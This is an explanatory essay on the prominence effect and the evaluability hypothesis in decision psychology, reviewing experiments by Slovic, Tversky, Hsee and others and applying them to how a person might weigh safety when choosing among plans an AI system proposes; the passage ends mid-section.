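# Prominence and evaluability: which attributes count when people simplify a choice, and whether safety is among them

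## What does it mean to say that an attribute survives simplification?

The prominence effect and the evaluability hypothesis, both from the psychology of decision making, help explain why people who compare options on several attributes often give some attributes very little weight. Psychologists have studied both ideas mostly with job candidates, consumer goods and public programmes, but they apply just as much to the newer task of judging plans that an AI system has drawn up.

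Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system how to move patient records to new software, and it returns five plans. Each plan lists four figures: how long the work takes, what it costs, the chance of a serious failure (such as lost or mixed-up records), and the date when harm from such a failure would appear. The manager has to pick one plan, and none is best on all four figures.

Eric Drexler proposed something close to this in *The Open Agency Model*. Generative models propose diverse plans, independent critics help select among them, other systems carry out the steps, and people give guidance and oversight. His present-day example is travel planning. Drexler does not say that a person makes the final choice, but anyone who oversees such a system may well have to approve a plan or choose between plans.

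### Attributes, weights and two kinds of rule

Each of the five plans the manager can pick is an option. An attribute is a way in which options differ, such as cost, speed or chance of failure. An attribute's weight is how much a difference in it counts compared with differences in the others. Of two attributes, the one people regard as more important is primary and the other is secondary.

Under a compensatory rule, an advantage on one attribute can make up for a disadvantage on another. The standard example is the weighted-additive rule, which Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, describes as follows: multiply each attribute value by the weight of the attribute, add up the products for each option, and take the option with the highest sum. In symbols, an option with values x₁, x₂, … xₙ has the total

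V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A person using a lexicographic rule picks the option that is best on the most important attribute and looks at the next attribute only to break a tie, without adding anything up.

The two rules can easily lead to different choices. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats. Flat A is 20 minutes from work, costs $1,450 a month and has one bedroom. Flat B is 25 minutes from work, costs $1,100 a month and has two bedrooms. If commuting time matters most to her and she follows the lexicographic rule, she takes Flat A because it is closer to work, without considering rent or bedrooms. Now suppose she trades the attributes off instead, valuing each minute saved on her commute at $20 of monthly rent and each bedroom at $150. Flat A then scores −(20 × 20) − 1,450 + 150 = −1,700, and Flat B scores −(20 × 25) − 1,100 + 300 = −1,300. She therefore takes Flat B, which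 is better by the equivalent of $400 a month.

An attribute survives simplification if some realistic change in its value would still change what the person picks. Under the weighted-additive rule, commuting time survives even though it is outweighed, because Flat A would win if Flat B were more than 45 minutes from work. Under the lexicographic rule, rent does not survive, because she would still take Flat A even if Flat B's rent were halved.

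On this definition, an attribute does not survive just because someone reads it. Pachur cites several studies in which people chose as if they had used only the first attribute that distinguished the options, yet the other attributes still seemed to affect how long they took and how confident they felt. Similarly, a manager could study the failure figures carefully, feel uneasy about them, and still pick the plan she would have picked without them.

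### Elimination by aspects, and when people use such rules

People facing a long list of options often start by crossing some off. The classic account is Amos Tversky's *Elimination by aspects* (1972), which Thaler and Sunstein illustrate in *Nudge* with someone looking for a flat. She takes the most important attribute, sets a cut-off (a commute of no more than thirty minutes), and drops every option that fails it, however good it is otherwise. She repeats this with the next most important attributes (rent of no more than $1,500, then at least two bedrooms) until one option remains or the list is short enough for her to weigh up the remaining options in a compensatory way.

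For the manager's five plans, the order of the attributes and the position of the cut-offs both matter a great deal. If she first removes every plan that takes longer than twelve weeks and then every plan over budget, she may have one plan left before she considers the chance of failure. If she starts with the chance of failure and removes every plan above 1%, safety has counted. But plans with a 0.9% and a 0.01% chance of failure both pass, and she ignores the large difference between them unless she comes back to it at the end.

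People turn to such rules more often as the number of options and attributes grows, although the evidence is stronger for options than for attributes. Payne (1982), in *Contingent Decision Behavior*, reviewed experiments in which people facing two options mostly made trade-offs, while people facing many options switched to elimination by aspects or similar rules. In one experiment 17 of 18 participants switched, and in another 14 of 25 did. Payne is more cautious about the effect of adding attributes. Two of the studies he covers found no change of rule, though in one of them people did become more selective about which attributes they processed.

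Later work makes a stronger case for attributes. Pachur had 80 people, mostly students in Basel, judge which of two diamonds was worth more. The screen showed all the information and the importance of each attribute. He then inferred each person's rule from their decisions and response times. With four attributes, only 5 of 40 people relied on the first attribute that separated the diamonds. With eight attributes, and a different pair of symbols for each, 12 of 20 did. Those who added up eight attributes took over three times as long as those who added up four, and they made more mistakes applying their own rule. Pachur's explanation is that people can take in about four items at a glance but have to count when there are more.

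Studies of product choice have found similar results. *Information Processing Patterns during Choice* (2025) reports three experiments in which people ignored more attributes when products had more of them, and fewer when they were more involved with the product. In *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, Grebitus and Roosen tracked the eye movements of 109 and then 117 participants while varying the numbers of attributes and options, and found that people ignored single attributes.

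It is not obvious how these findings apply to a manager comparing five plans on four figures each. Pachur's participants could still cope with about four attributes, and a decision about patient records should hold her attention better than most purchases. But five options is well beyond the two at which people usually make trade-offs. Pachur's diamonds were also easier to evaluate than plans are. Each attribute took one of two values, and he trained people beforehand until they knew which value was the good one, so they didn't have to work out whether a figure like a 0.5% chance of failure is good.

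Dropping an attribute is not always a mistake. Whether it is depends on how much the attribute should have mattered to the person choosing. *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* examines how well simple rules perform when a person's true preferences follow a weighted sum and each attribute has only two values. A fixed version of elimination by aspects does very well over a range of conditions. It does less well when preferences are strongly compensatory, meaning that several smaller advantages should be able to outweigh one large one.

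### Choice, matching, and seeing one plan or several

How much an attribute counts also depends on the task. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of work from 1988, distinguish choice from matching. In choice, a person picks one of the options shown. In matching, a person fills in a missing value so that two options become equally attractive. In one of their examples, the person states what chance of winning $750 is as attractive as a 1 in 10 chance of winning $2,500.

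The standard theory of preference assumes that choice and matching reveal the same ranking, just as a pan balance and a spring scale should agree on which of two stones is heavier. Tversky and his co-authors call this assumption procedure invariance. It could fail if, for example, the manager is given two plans. Plan A takes 10 weeks and has a 2% chance of serious failure. Plan B takes 14 weeks, and its chance of failure is left blank. When asked what figure would make the plans equally attractive, she writes 1.5%. The true figure for Plan B is 0.5%, so by her own answer Plan B is better. If she still picks Plan A when simply asked to choose, speed has counted for more in her choice than in her matching. This pattern is the prominence effect, in which the primary attribute weighs more in choice than in matching.

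In both of these tasks the manager has two plans to compare, but often she will have only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, call it joint evaluation when people judge options side by side, and separate evaluation when they judge one option without seeing the others. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree. A house-hunter may first compare several houses on the market, turn them all down, and then accept or reject new ones as they come up, while still remembering the earlier ones. Someone who approves AI plans one after another is in much the same position as the house-hunter at that later stage, while someone who picks among five plans on one screen is in joint evaluation.

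The difference matters for risk even when the manager doesn't simplify. If all five plans have the same 2% chance of serious failure, that figure can't help her choose between them, whether she uses a weighted sum or a cut-off. It can affect her decision only if she is free to reject all five. Even a very careful person whose only job is to say which plan is best can therefore recommend one with a safety problem that every plan shares.

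### Outranked, or impossible to judge

So there are two different reasons why the chance of failure might not affect the manager's decision, even though the plans differ on it.

She may regard something else as more important. She knows that 2% is worse than 0.5%, and she may even have a good idea of how much worse, but the deadline is the primary attribute for her, so she chooses the faster plan. The prominence effect describes this case.

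The figure may also mean nothing to the manager. Evaluability is how well a person can tell whether a value on an attribute is good or bad. According to the evaluability hypothesis, an attribute has little influence when people cannot tell. Hsee and colleagues assume throughout that people care about the attribute and know which direction is better. The manager can know exactly what a 0.5% chance is and still have no idea whether it is ordinary or alarming for a project of this kind. With a fixed deadline of twelve weeks, by contrast, she can tell at once that a fourteen-week plan is late.

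Showing her a second plan beside the first helps separate the two cases. If she could not judge 0.5% on its own, she can at least see which plan is safer when it appears beside 2%, so safety can begin to count. If the deadline matters more to her than safety, the comparison does not remove the cause, because the prominence effect arises in joint evaluation, where both choice and matching take place. Hsee and colleagues therefore say evaluability explains different phenomena from prominence and is not a rival explanation, though they add that the two are often mixed together in practice. Moving from approving one plan to choosing among several changes what the person can see, and usually also changes the question she is answering.

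Whether risk and safety are the attributes most likely to be lost is therefore two questions, and the answers may differ. The first is about prominence, which depends on how people rank the attributes. Safety will count for more when people choose than when they work out an exact trade-off if they regard it as the primary attribute, and for less if they put speed or cost first. The second is about evaluability, which depends on whether people can make sense of the values. Risk could be hard to evaluate even for people who rank it first, since most people have little practice judging small probabilities and distant dates. A manager who sincerely puts patients before deadlines might approve a plan with a 2% chance of failure as readily as one with a 0.5% chance if she only ever sees one of them.

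## Why does the most important attribute count for more in choice than in matching?

Under the standard theory of preference, the most important attribute should count equally in choice and matching, because the theory assumes that both tasks give the same ranking. Experimenters can test this assumption, called procedure invariance, without first knowing anything about a person's values.

### How a matching answer reveals a preference

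Tversky and colleagues tested it with a problem about hiring a production engineer. Candidate X scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, and candidate Y scored 78 and 91. The problem described technical knowledge as more important, which makes it the primary attribute. One group chose a candidate, and 65% of them took X.

A different group saw the same candidates with one of the four scores left blank, and filled in the score that would make the candidates equally good. Suppose the blank is Y's score for human relations, which is actually 91. If someone writes 85, he thinks a Y with 85 would be as good as X, so he must prefer the actual Y to X. If he writes 95, he must prefer X, because the actual Y scores less than it would need to equal X. An experimenter can therefore infer from each matching answer which candidate the person prefers. Only 34% of the answers favoured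 X.

This reasoning assumes that a higher score is better than a lower one and that preferences are transitive. Here, transitivity means that someone who ranks the actual Y above a version of Y that scores 85, and ranks that version equal to X, also ranks the actual Y above X. Hardly anyone would want to give up either assumption in a case this simple, so the result is a problem for the standard theory. About two thirds of people prefer X judging by their choices, but about two thirds prefer Y judging by their matching answers.

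### Slovic's pairs of equal value

The effect first appeared in research on a different question, how people choose between two options that they value equally. Many theories of choice implied that they pick at random. In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (a 1974 technical report, published as a journal article in 1975), Slovic predicted that they would choose the option that is better on the more important attribute.

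In his main experiment, 101 students at the University of Oregon filled in a missing value in each of ten pairs to make the two options equal. After an unrelated task about jobs, they chose one option from each of their own pairs. A week later they divided 100 points between the two attributes to show how important each was, and then chose again.

| Pair | Attributes | Average points for the more important attribute | Chose the option better on it |
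|---|---|---|---|
| Gift packages | cash, coupon book | 73 | 88% |
| Baseball teams | wins against the top team, wins against the bottom team | 71 | 85% |
| College applicants | English, motivation | 61 | 81% |
| Secretarial applicants | typing speed, accuracy | 60 | 79% |
| Routes to work | distance, time | 68 | 79% |
| Car tyres | cost, tread life | 58 | 79% |
| Baseball players | batting average, home runs | 63 | 77% |
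| Readers | speed, comprehension | 65 | 77% |
| TV commercials | number per hour, time taken per hour | 68 | 68% |
| Athletes | chin-ups, sit-ups | 58 | 64% |

The average is 78%, compared with 50% for random picking. Tversky and his co-authors later reported 76%, because they used the group's overall ranking of the attributes, while Slovic used each student's own. When the students chose a second time, about 80% of their choices were the same. The tendency was somewhat stronger for pairs whose attributes differed more in importance (rank correlation 0.52), although the tyres and the commercials show that this relation is loose.

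Memory of the matching task probably doesn't explain the pattern. In an earlier experiment, Slovic had 41 students at the University of Michigan equate two baseball players. Three weeks later, he had them rank four players, including the same two, and a week after that they ranked the two again with different filler players. Twenty-two students ranked the player with the better batting average higher both times, and six ranked the home-run hitter higher both times. Chance would have produced about ten of each.

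Even so, none of this contradicts procedure invariance. A person who is indifferent between two options loses nothing by taking either, so the standard theory allows him to break the tie however he likes. He might always break ties by the primary attribute but otherwise weigh the attributes the same way in choice and matching. The primary attribute would then have extra influence only when he was indifferent.

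Slovic had a different worry, that the options might not have been equal to begin with. Random errors in matching would be harmless, since they would favour one option about as often as the other. But people might systematically give the primary attribute too little weight when they fill in the missing value. He tried two ways to avoid this bias.

In one experiment, 14 students who smoked compared bundles of cigarettes and money. They learned to sort bundles into those they would accept in place of a reference bundle and those they would refuse, then narrowed the gap between the two groups until they could draw a boundary. Their answers affected what they took home, so they had a reason to be careful. Slovic then had them choose between bundles on the same boundary. He dropped five students whose boundaries depended heavily on which reference bundle he had used. Of the other nine, five reliably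 chose the bundle with more money and one the bundle with more cigarettes, one favoured a particular point on each boundary, and two showed no consistent preference.

In his other attempt, he skipped matching and told 11 staff members at his institute to assume that one typist's advantage in speed exactly offset another's advantage in quality. Ten picked the typist with better quality. This removes any error in matching, but it makes the problem of ties worse, because people can now only be breaking a tie.

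### Separate groups, and the price of a life

The 1988 design avoids both difficulties. One group of people chooses and another matches, and the experimenters set the options' values, so there is no reason to expect many people to find the two options equal.

The most striking result came from a problem about road safety. Under Programme X, 500 people would die each year and the cost would be $55 million. Under Programme Y, 570 people would die each year and the cost would be $12 million. The number of deaths is the primary attribute and cost is the secondary one. About two thirds of the people asked to choose between the programmes chose X.

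Programme X costs $43 million more than Y and saves 70 more lives, which works out at

$43 million ÷ 70 ≈ $0.61 million per life.

So anyone who chooses X should think that preventing a death is worth at least $0.61 million. Suppose X's cost is blank and a person has to fill it in. If she thinks a life is worth $0.3 million, the 70 extra lives are worth $21 million to her, and she writes $12 million + $21 million = $33 million. X's actual price of $55 million is more than she would pay, so her answer counts as a preference for Y. Only an answer above $55 million would count as a preference for X.

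Only 4% of the matching answers favoured X. A transport ministry that followed public opinion would therefore spend the extra $43 million if it asked people to choose, but not if it asked them to match.

Breaking ties can't account for a gap like this. If only 4% of people truly preferred X, roughly another 60% would have to be exactly indifferent between the two programmes at the figures shown, and nearly all of them would have to break the tie in X's favour. That is hard to believe, because nobody had adjusted the figures to make each person indifferent.

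Tversky, Sattath and Slovic ran six problems of this kind, including one about a profit-sharing scheme with payments after one year and after four. In all six, the primary attribute counted for more in choice than in matching. This might have been because people who choose see all four values, one more than people who match. Seeing $55 million in print, for instance, could suggest that it is a normal price for a road safety programme. So Tversky and his colleagues ran a version that gave people in both tasks the same information, and the primary attribute still counted for more in choice.

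### Weights that depend on the task

Their contingent weighting model describes the effect by letting the weights vary with the task. In its linear form, an option with value x₁ on the primary attribute and x₂ on the secondary attribute has the total

V = αx₁ + βx₂

where both attributes run so that more is better (deaths prevented and money saved, in the road safety problem). This is the weighted sum from the previous section with one difference. A person uses the weights α_c and β_c when choosing, and α_m and β_m when matching. Doubling both weights would leave every preference unchanged, so all that matters is the ratio β/α, which is the weight of the secondary attribute relative to the primary one. The size of the effect is then

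θ = (β_c/α_c) ÷ (β_m/α_m)

or in words, the relative weight of the secondary attribute in choice divided by its relative weight in matching. Procedure invariance requires θ = 1. A value below 1 is a prominence effect. At θ = 0 the secondary attribute has no weight at all in choice, as under the lexicographic rule, except that the lexicographic rule still uses it to break ties.

For the road safety problem, θ was 0.19, so a dollar counted about a fifth as much relative to a life when people chose as when they matched. The model implies a price of α/β dollars per life, because that many dollars change βx₂ by as much as one life changes αx₁. This price is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times as high in choice as in matching.

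People would contradict themselves if their matching answers implied a price between about $117,000 and $614,000 a life. Suppose someone's matching answer implies $200,000. At that rate the 70 lives are worth $14 million, well short of the extra $43 million, so her matching answer favours Y. In choice her implied price rises to about $1.05 million a life, the 70 lives are worth about $74 million, and she takes X. People whose matching price is below the range prefer Y in both tasks, and people above it prefer X in both.

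Theta is an estimate for a group, however, so a value of 0.19 could arise in different ways. Everyone who chooses may give cost about a fifth of the relative weight it had in matching. Or most people may ignore cost completely while the rest weigh it just as they do in matching, in which case only a minority would still consider cost when choosing.

### Is the primary attribute just easier to defend?

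The model measures the effect but doesn't explain it. Slovic's explanation was that people want to settle a hard choice in a way they can easily justify to themselves and others. Anyone can understand the reason "It was better on the thing that matters most," but people could dispute the claim that "seven points of technical knowledge are worth about ten of human relations." A person who fills in a missing value in a matching task has no such choice to justify, because she hasn't turned anything down.

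Slovic recorded interviews with six more employees, all typists, about the choice between the fast typist and the neat one. One refused to choose because she considered the two equal, and said she would be happy to flip a coin. The other five chose the neat typist. One of them explained that people who receive a document see how it looks but not how long it took. She also rejected flipping a coin, particularly for a decision about human beings.

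Slovic suspected that people have the same habit outside the laboratory. His example came from a case study of Zero Defects, a programme for reducing faulty work that more than 12,000 firms adopted. The programme was hard to argue against, because faulty products can do a lot of harm and motivated employees can get the job right first time. Many firms then found that productivity fell, that they missed deadlines and that they scrapped more goods, and a high percentage gave the programme up. This fits Slovic's account, but it does not test the prominence effect, because nobody asked the firms what trade-off between quality and output they would have accepted before they adopted the programme.

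This explanation has some problems. Slovic's first 11 staff members did not know when they chose that he would ask for their reasons, so they can only have been justifying the choice to themselves. Montgomery, Selart and colleagues (1994), in *The Judgment-Choice Discrepancy*, had some of their participants think aloud while they chose. If a wish for good reasons drives the effect, one might expect it to grow when people have to put their reasoning into words, but it didn't. This result is fairly weak evidence, since the group had only 12 people and thinking aloud in front of an experimenter is not the same as answering to a boss.

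### Does the form of the answer matter?

Tversky and his co-authors preferred to explain the effect by the fit between the task and the way a person handles the information, which psychologists call strategy compatibility. A choice calls for a qualitative answer about which option is better. Going by the most important attribute is also qualitative, since a person only needs to see which option is ahead on it. Matching calls for a number, which she can't produce without comparing the size of the difference on one attribute with the size of the difference on the other.

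The prominence effect is easy to confuse with scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute gains weight when people have to answer in its units. For example, money counts for more when people state a price. This could explain part of the road safety result, because people filling in a cost are thinking about dollars.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared five tasks involving options with two attributes, such as price and quality. People were most likely to favour the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one to the other. They were least likely to do so when they matched options or stated a sum of money worth as much as an option. Ratings on a scale fell in between. Fischer and Hawkins concluded that the tasks differ according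 to whether they are qualitative or quantitative, as strategy compatibility predicts, and that scale compatibility has a much smaller effect when the outcomes are certain.

Ratings are a problem for this account. A rating from 0 to 100 is a number, so on this account it should encourage people to weigh both attributes, much as matching does. Montgomery and his colleagues gave 72 students in Gothenburg eight problems with four options each. In each problem, two options were a pair that a separate group had matched, and the other two were slightly worse versions of them. Half the students chose an option and half rated all four. Those who chose picked the option that was best on the primary attribute about 65% of the time, and those who rated gave it the top rating about 64% of the time.

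The students who rated the options may have picked a favourite first and then given it the highest number. Montgomery and his colleagues suspected the same of their earlier experiment, in which ratings differed from choices when the options appeared one at a time but not when they appeared together. They used four options in the later study partly to make it harder for students to pick a favourite before rating.

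Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, ruled it out more directly by having people rate medical treatments one by one. The treatments varied in effectiveness and pain relief. In matching, effectiveness had 1.85 times the weight of pain relief. In the ratings it had 4.25 times the weight. On the same measure as θ, with ratings in place of choices, that comes to about 0.44, so it is a large effect for a task in which nobody chose anything. (The sample was small, with 16 people in this condition, and Selart and his co-authors had to leave four of them out of the comparison.)

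So a prominence effect also occurs in ratings, which means that the need for a qualitative answer can't fully explain the effect. It may be weaker in ratings than in choice, at least when people see one option at a time, which would fit Fischer and Hawkins's findings.

### Changing the options in one's head

The Gothenburg group had two other ideas. One is restructuring, in which people who have to choose change how they see the options until one looks clearly better. They play up the difference on the primary attribute and play down the difference on the secondary one. A typist did this in Slovic's recorded interview. She first suggested that the neat candidate might not be all that slow, then decided that neat work was a sign of higher intelligence and that the neat candidate would bring more imagination to the job. Slovic had to keep telling her that the two were equal.

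If people restructure when they choose, they should come to see a low score on the secondary attribute as less bad, whereas merely ignoring the attribute would leave their opinion of its values unchanged. Strategy compatibility doesn't predict this shift in opinion. Montgomery and his colleagues looked for it in two ways, with mixed results. Think-aloud reports showed more restructuring in choices than in ratings. But when other students scored how attractive each attribute value was, just before choosing or rating, their scores gave no sign that those who chose restructured more. Restructuring also doesn't explain why ratings show the prominence effect, because it was proposed as something people do when they have to choose.

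The group's other idea, structure compatibility, is that the primary attribute gains weight when people have to reduce the information they are given to a simpler answer. A choice or a rating reduces four values to a single response. In matching, a person states what change on one attribute would make up for a given change on the other, so her answer is about as complex as the question. In *Preference Reversals in Judgment and Choice*, a doctoral thesis that brings together four studies by the group, Selart (1994) found structure compatibility the more workable explanation overall and restructuring better suited to choices than to ratings. He did not think any single explanation was enough.

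### Telling options apart or making them equal

Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999), in *Goal-based construction of preferences*, instead proposed that the primary attribute gets more weight when the goal of a task is to differentiate among options, and less when the goal is to equate them. Someone trying to tell two plans apart looks for a difference that settles the matter, and the most important attribute is the natural place to look. To make the plans equal, she has to consider both differences, because one must offset the other.

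This fits the five tasks that Fischer and Hawkins compared. People differentiate between the options when they choose one or judge how much better one is, and they equate two things when they match options or name a sum of money worth as much as an option. Ratings could belong to either group, depending on whether a person uses the scale to spread the options out or to describe each one by itself, which might be why the studies disagree about them.

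Most of these results fit strategy compatibility too, since the tasks that separate options also tend to call for qualitative answers. Telling the accounts apart requires a task in which people give qualitative answers to find the point where two options are equal. Slovic's smokers did something close to this, because they worked out their boundaries by making a qualitative judgment, whether to accept or refuse one bundle in place of another. If qualitative judgments were enough to produce the effect, money would already have received extra weight when they drew the boundaries, and their later choices between bundles on the same boundary should have split about evenly. Five of the nine took more money anyway. This is weak evidence, since there were only nine people and they may have been breaking ties, but it slightly favors the goal of the task over the form of the answer as the explanation.

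The task-goal account seems the best, mainly because it covers the widest range of tasks. It is also compatible with some of the others, since someone trying to tell two options apart may restructure them in the process, and may like the result more because it is easy to defend. All of the accounts imply that the manager with her five plans will probably give more weight to whatever she considers most important than she would if she worked out the trade-off, because she is choosing, her goal is to tell the plans apart, and her answer is the name of a plan.

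### Later tests

Later studies have largely confirmed the effect, though not for every attribute. The attribute that gains weight can be a probability. In a second experiment by Selart, Boe and Gärling, one attribute was the chance that a medical treatment would work and the other was how effective it was, or how much pain it relieved. In matching, participants treated the probability as the more important attribute, and they gave it even more weight in both choices and ratings.

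Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) reused Slovic's method with a much larger group in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*. About 1,000 people at two Swedish campuses compared pairs of medical projects that helped different kinds of patient and filled in a number that made the projects equally attractive. At least a month later, 150 of them chose between the projects they had matched.

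Of those who had valued children's lives more highly than adults' in the matching task, 73% chose the project that helped fewer children over the one that helped more adults. They had already allowed for the greater value they placed on children when matching, and then favoured children again when choosing. The results for sex were odder, because nearly nine in ten people gave matching answers that valued men and women equally, but of the 135 people who had answered that way and later had to choose, 114 helped the women.

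The effect did not appear for personal responsibility. Of the 46 people who had given extra value to patients who partly caused their own disease, only 18 chose to help those patients. A slim majority, 58 of 99 people, chose a project with no risk of a deadly side effect over one that helped more patients.

Everyone chose between options they had matched themselves, so the problem of ties returns. Erlandsson and colleagues encouraged people who found two projects equal to flip a coin or throw a die, but most clearly did not. When the two projects were identical, choices still split 89 to 57 in favour of the one listed first. An even split is therefore not quite the right benchmark, but a preference for the first project can't explain the result for children, who were in the project listed second.

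### Which task shows what people really want?

One could argue that matching reflects people's values better than choice does, because it makes them consider both attributes. If so, people give the most important attribute too much weight when they choose, and the road safety programme that most of them picked is poor value for money by their own standards.

But matching also has problems. In the experiment on effectiveness and pain relief, the relative weight of effectiveness ranged from 1.35 to 3.47 depending on which of the four values was blank. It was higher when people filled in an effectiveness score than when they filled in a pain relief score, as scale compatibility predicts. Slovic had to drop five of his 14 smokers because their trade-offs shifted so much with the reference bundle. If a person's exchange rate depends on which value is blank, it is hard to call that rate her true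 preference. Most people also have little practice at matching, whereas they choose between things every day.

Choice could also be the more considered response in some cases. A person who chooses the more expensive road safety programme may believe that a government shouldn't let people die to save this amount of money, and may still believe it after thinking it over. In the matching task, she has to give a rate for trading lives against money without being asked whether she accepts such a trade at all.

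The question would have a clear answer if people were acting on someone else's known preferences, because we could check which task led them to follow those preferences most closely. *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* (Huber, Ariely and Fischer, 2002) compared choice, rating and matching in such a setting. The hospital manager also acts for other people, but her patients have never told her how many weeks of delay they would accept for a given cut in the chance of lost records.

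For personal preferences, probably neither task reveals a trade-off rate that people already had. They seem to work out at least part of the trade-off when asked, and how they are asked affects the result. Some answers are still better than others. If someone points out to the manager that her choice of Plan A contradicts her matching answer, she may decide that she underrated the deadline when she filled in the blank, or that she forgot about safety when she chose. Either way, she will have considered both attributes and her own inconsistency before deciding, which is more than she did in either task.

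## What makes an attribute hard to evaluate?

Even an attribute that matters a lot to people can lose its influence when they see only one option.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed this with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. He asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were studying music and to say how much they would pay. Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one with 10,000 entries.

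A music student presumably cares more about a dictionary's contents than its cover. But few students know how many entries a music dictionary usually has, so neither 10,000 nor 20,000 means much to them by itself, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When the dictionaries are side by side, students can see that one has twice as many entries as the other, even though they still don't know what number is normal.

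According to Hsee, an attribute is hard to evaluate when people don't know how its values are distributed, such as which values are typical and which are the best and worst. A hard attribute then has less influence in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation, and an easy attribute has more. So if preferences reverse, the hypothesis predicts that people will favour the option that is better on the hard attribute when they see both options together, and the one that is better on the easy attribute when they see each alone.

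Evaluability depends on the person as well as the attribute. In an example from Hsee and colleagues, a traveller can't tell whether $50 a night is a good price for a hotel room abroad, but a local could tell at once. Attributes with only two possible values, such as whether an accountant has a licence, are usually easy for everyone to evaluate, because a person who sees one value knows whether it is the better or the worse of the two.

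The dictionary's cover was a yes-or-no attribute, so people who see a single option may just go by yes-or-no facts. Hsee tested this with two numerical attributes. He asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago what salary they would offer a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 on the university's five-point scale. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9.

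Students who saw both candidates offered about $33,200 to the more experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one offered $26,800 to the more experienced candidate and $32,700 to the one with better grades. Offers to the candidate with better grades were similar in both cases, but offers to the experienced candidate were $6,400 lower when students saw only that candidate and could not tell that 70 programs was a lot.

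### Flat lines, steps and slopes

How much people know about an attribute determines how finely they can tell its values apart. Hsee and colleagues describe this with an evaluation function, v(x), which measures how good a value x seems to someone who sees it without another value to compare it with.

If people know only which direction is better, the function is a flat line. Every value seems roughly neutral.

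If people also know the neutral point, the value that is neither good nor bad, the function is a step. Values on one side of that point all seem about equally good, and values on the other side all seem about equally bad.

If they know the best and worst possible values, the function is a slope. In its simplest form,

v(x) = (x − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

so that the worst value scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose two applicants to a business school score 610 and 590 on an entrance test. If scores run from 550 to 650, v is 0.6 for one applicant and 0.4 for the other, a difference of 0.2. If scores run from 400 to 800, the difference is only 0.05. The same 20 points therefore seem four times as large on the narrower range.

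In practice, people who know only the average still guess that a score far above it is better than one just above it, and people who know only the range often treat its midpoint as neutral. Both habits make the evaluation function S-shaped. Beattie and Baron found in 1991 that the width of the range seems to matter only for unfamiliar attributes.

Hsee and colleagues tested the three cases by asking 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university. Every student learned that the applicant had taken an exam in her own country, that it was a good measure of potential, and that higher scores were better. Each student saw one of four scores and rated her potential from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good).

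| What students knew about the exam | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

When students had no further information, their ratings differed so little that the differences could be chance. Students who didn't know that 1,100 was the worst possible score rated an applicant with that score 5.13, slightly better than neutral. Students who knew the range rated the same score 3.04.

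In the middle row, students who knew the average rated 1,100 and 1,200 almost the same, and likewise 1,300 and 1,400, but their ratings jumped by 1.69 between 1,200 and 1,300. This step looks much like the cut-offs in elimination by aspects, except that the students had not decided to ignore anything. The hospital manager could likewise treat 1% as a cut-off without meaning to, if all she knows is that about 1% of projects like hers fail badly.

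### Making a reversal appear and disappear

Hsee both created and removed reversals between joint and separate evaluation by changing what people knew, as should be possible if evaluability causes them.

To create one, he showed 98 students one or both of two televisions, with ratings for clarity and warranty. Television A scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and television B scored 40 and 18. At first he said only that higher ratings were better, so both attributes were hard to evaluate. Students offered more for A whether they saw one television or both, although the difference among those who saw only one was small enough that it could have been chance. Then he told them that the warranty rating was its length in months. Those who saw both still offered more for A, but those who saw only one now tended to offer more for B.

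He had told them nothing new about clarity, and they had no reason to care less about it. Clarity lost influence in separate evaluation because the other attribute had become easier to judge. An attribute can therefore lose influence just because people understand the figures given for other attributes.

To remove a reversal, Hsee used two multi-disc CD players. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. He told all 202 students that lower distortion means better sound quality. Some also read a sentence giving the range for most players on the market, from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). The table shows the average price each group would pay.

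| What students knew about distortion | Players seen | 5 discs, 0.003% | 20 discs, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is better | both | $228 | $204 |
| Less is better | one | $212 | $256 |
| Less is better, and the range | both | $222 | $186 |
| Less is better, and the range | one | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students who saw both players offered more for the one that sounded better, while those who saw only one player offered more if it was the one that held more discs. With the range, both groups offered more for the better-sounding player, so the reversal disappeared.

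Most of the change came from the player with poor sound. In separate evaluation, its price fell by $79, while the better-sounding player's price rose by only $10. Students who didn't know the range had overvalued a player near the bottom of the market, much as students in the exam study were too generous to an applicant with the lowest possible score.

### Is evaluability just importance under another name?

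Hsee considered whether prominence could explain his results, supposing that the most important attribute also counts for more in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation. The results for dictionaries and programmers would fit this explanation if students regarded number of entries and experience as the primary attributes.

Prominence doesn't explain why the reversal with the CD players occurred in only one group of students, since sound quality was presumably as important to those who knew the range as to those who did not.

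The extra sentence about the range of distortion had its main effect on students who lacked a comparison, as the evaluability hypothesis implies. Among students who saw only one player, the better-sounding player went from $44 behind to $45 ahead. Among those who saw both, its lead grew only from $24 to $36. This supports Hsee's assumption that the sentence left the importance of sound quality unchanged. If it had made students think about sound more, it should have had a large effect in joint evaluation too.

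The difference between the two effects is easier to see in symbols. Take the weighted sum from earlier, but replace each value with how good it seems:

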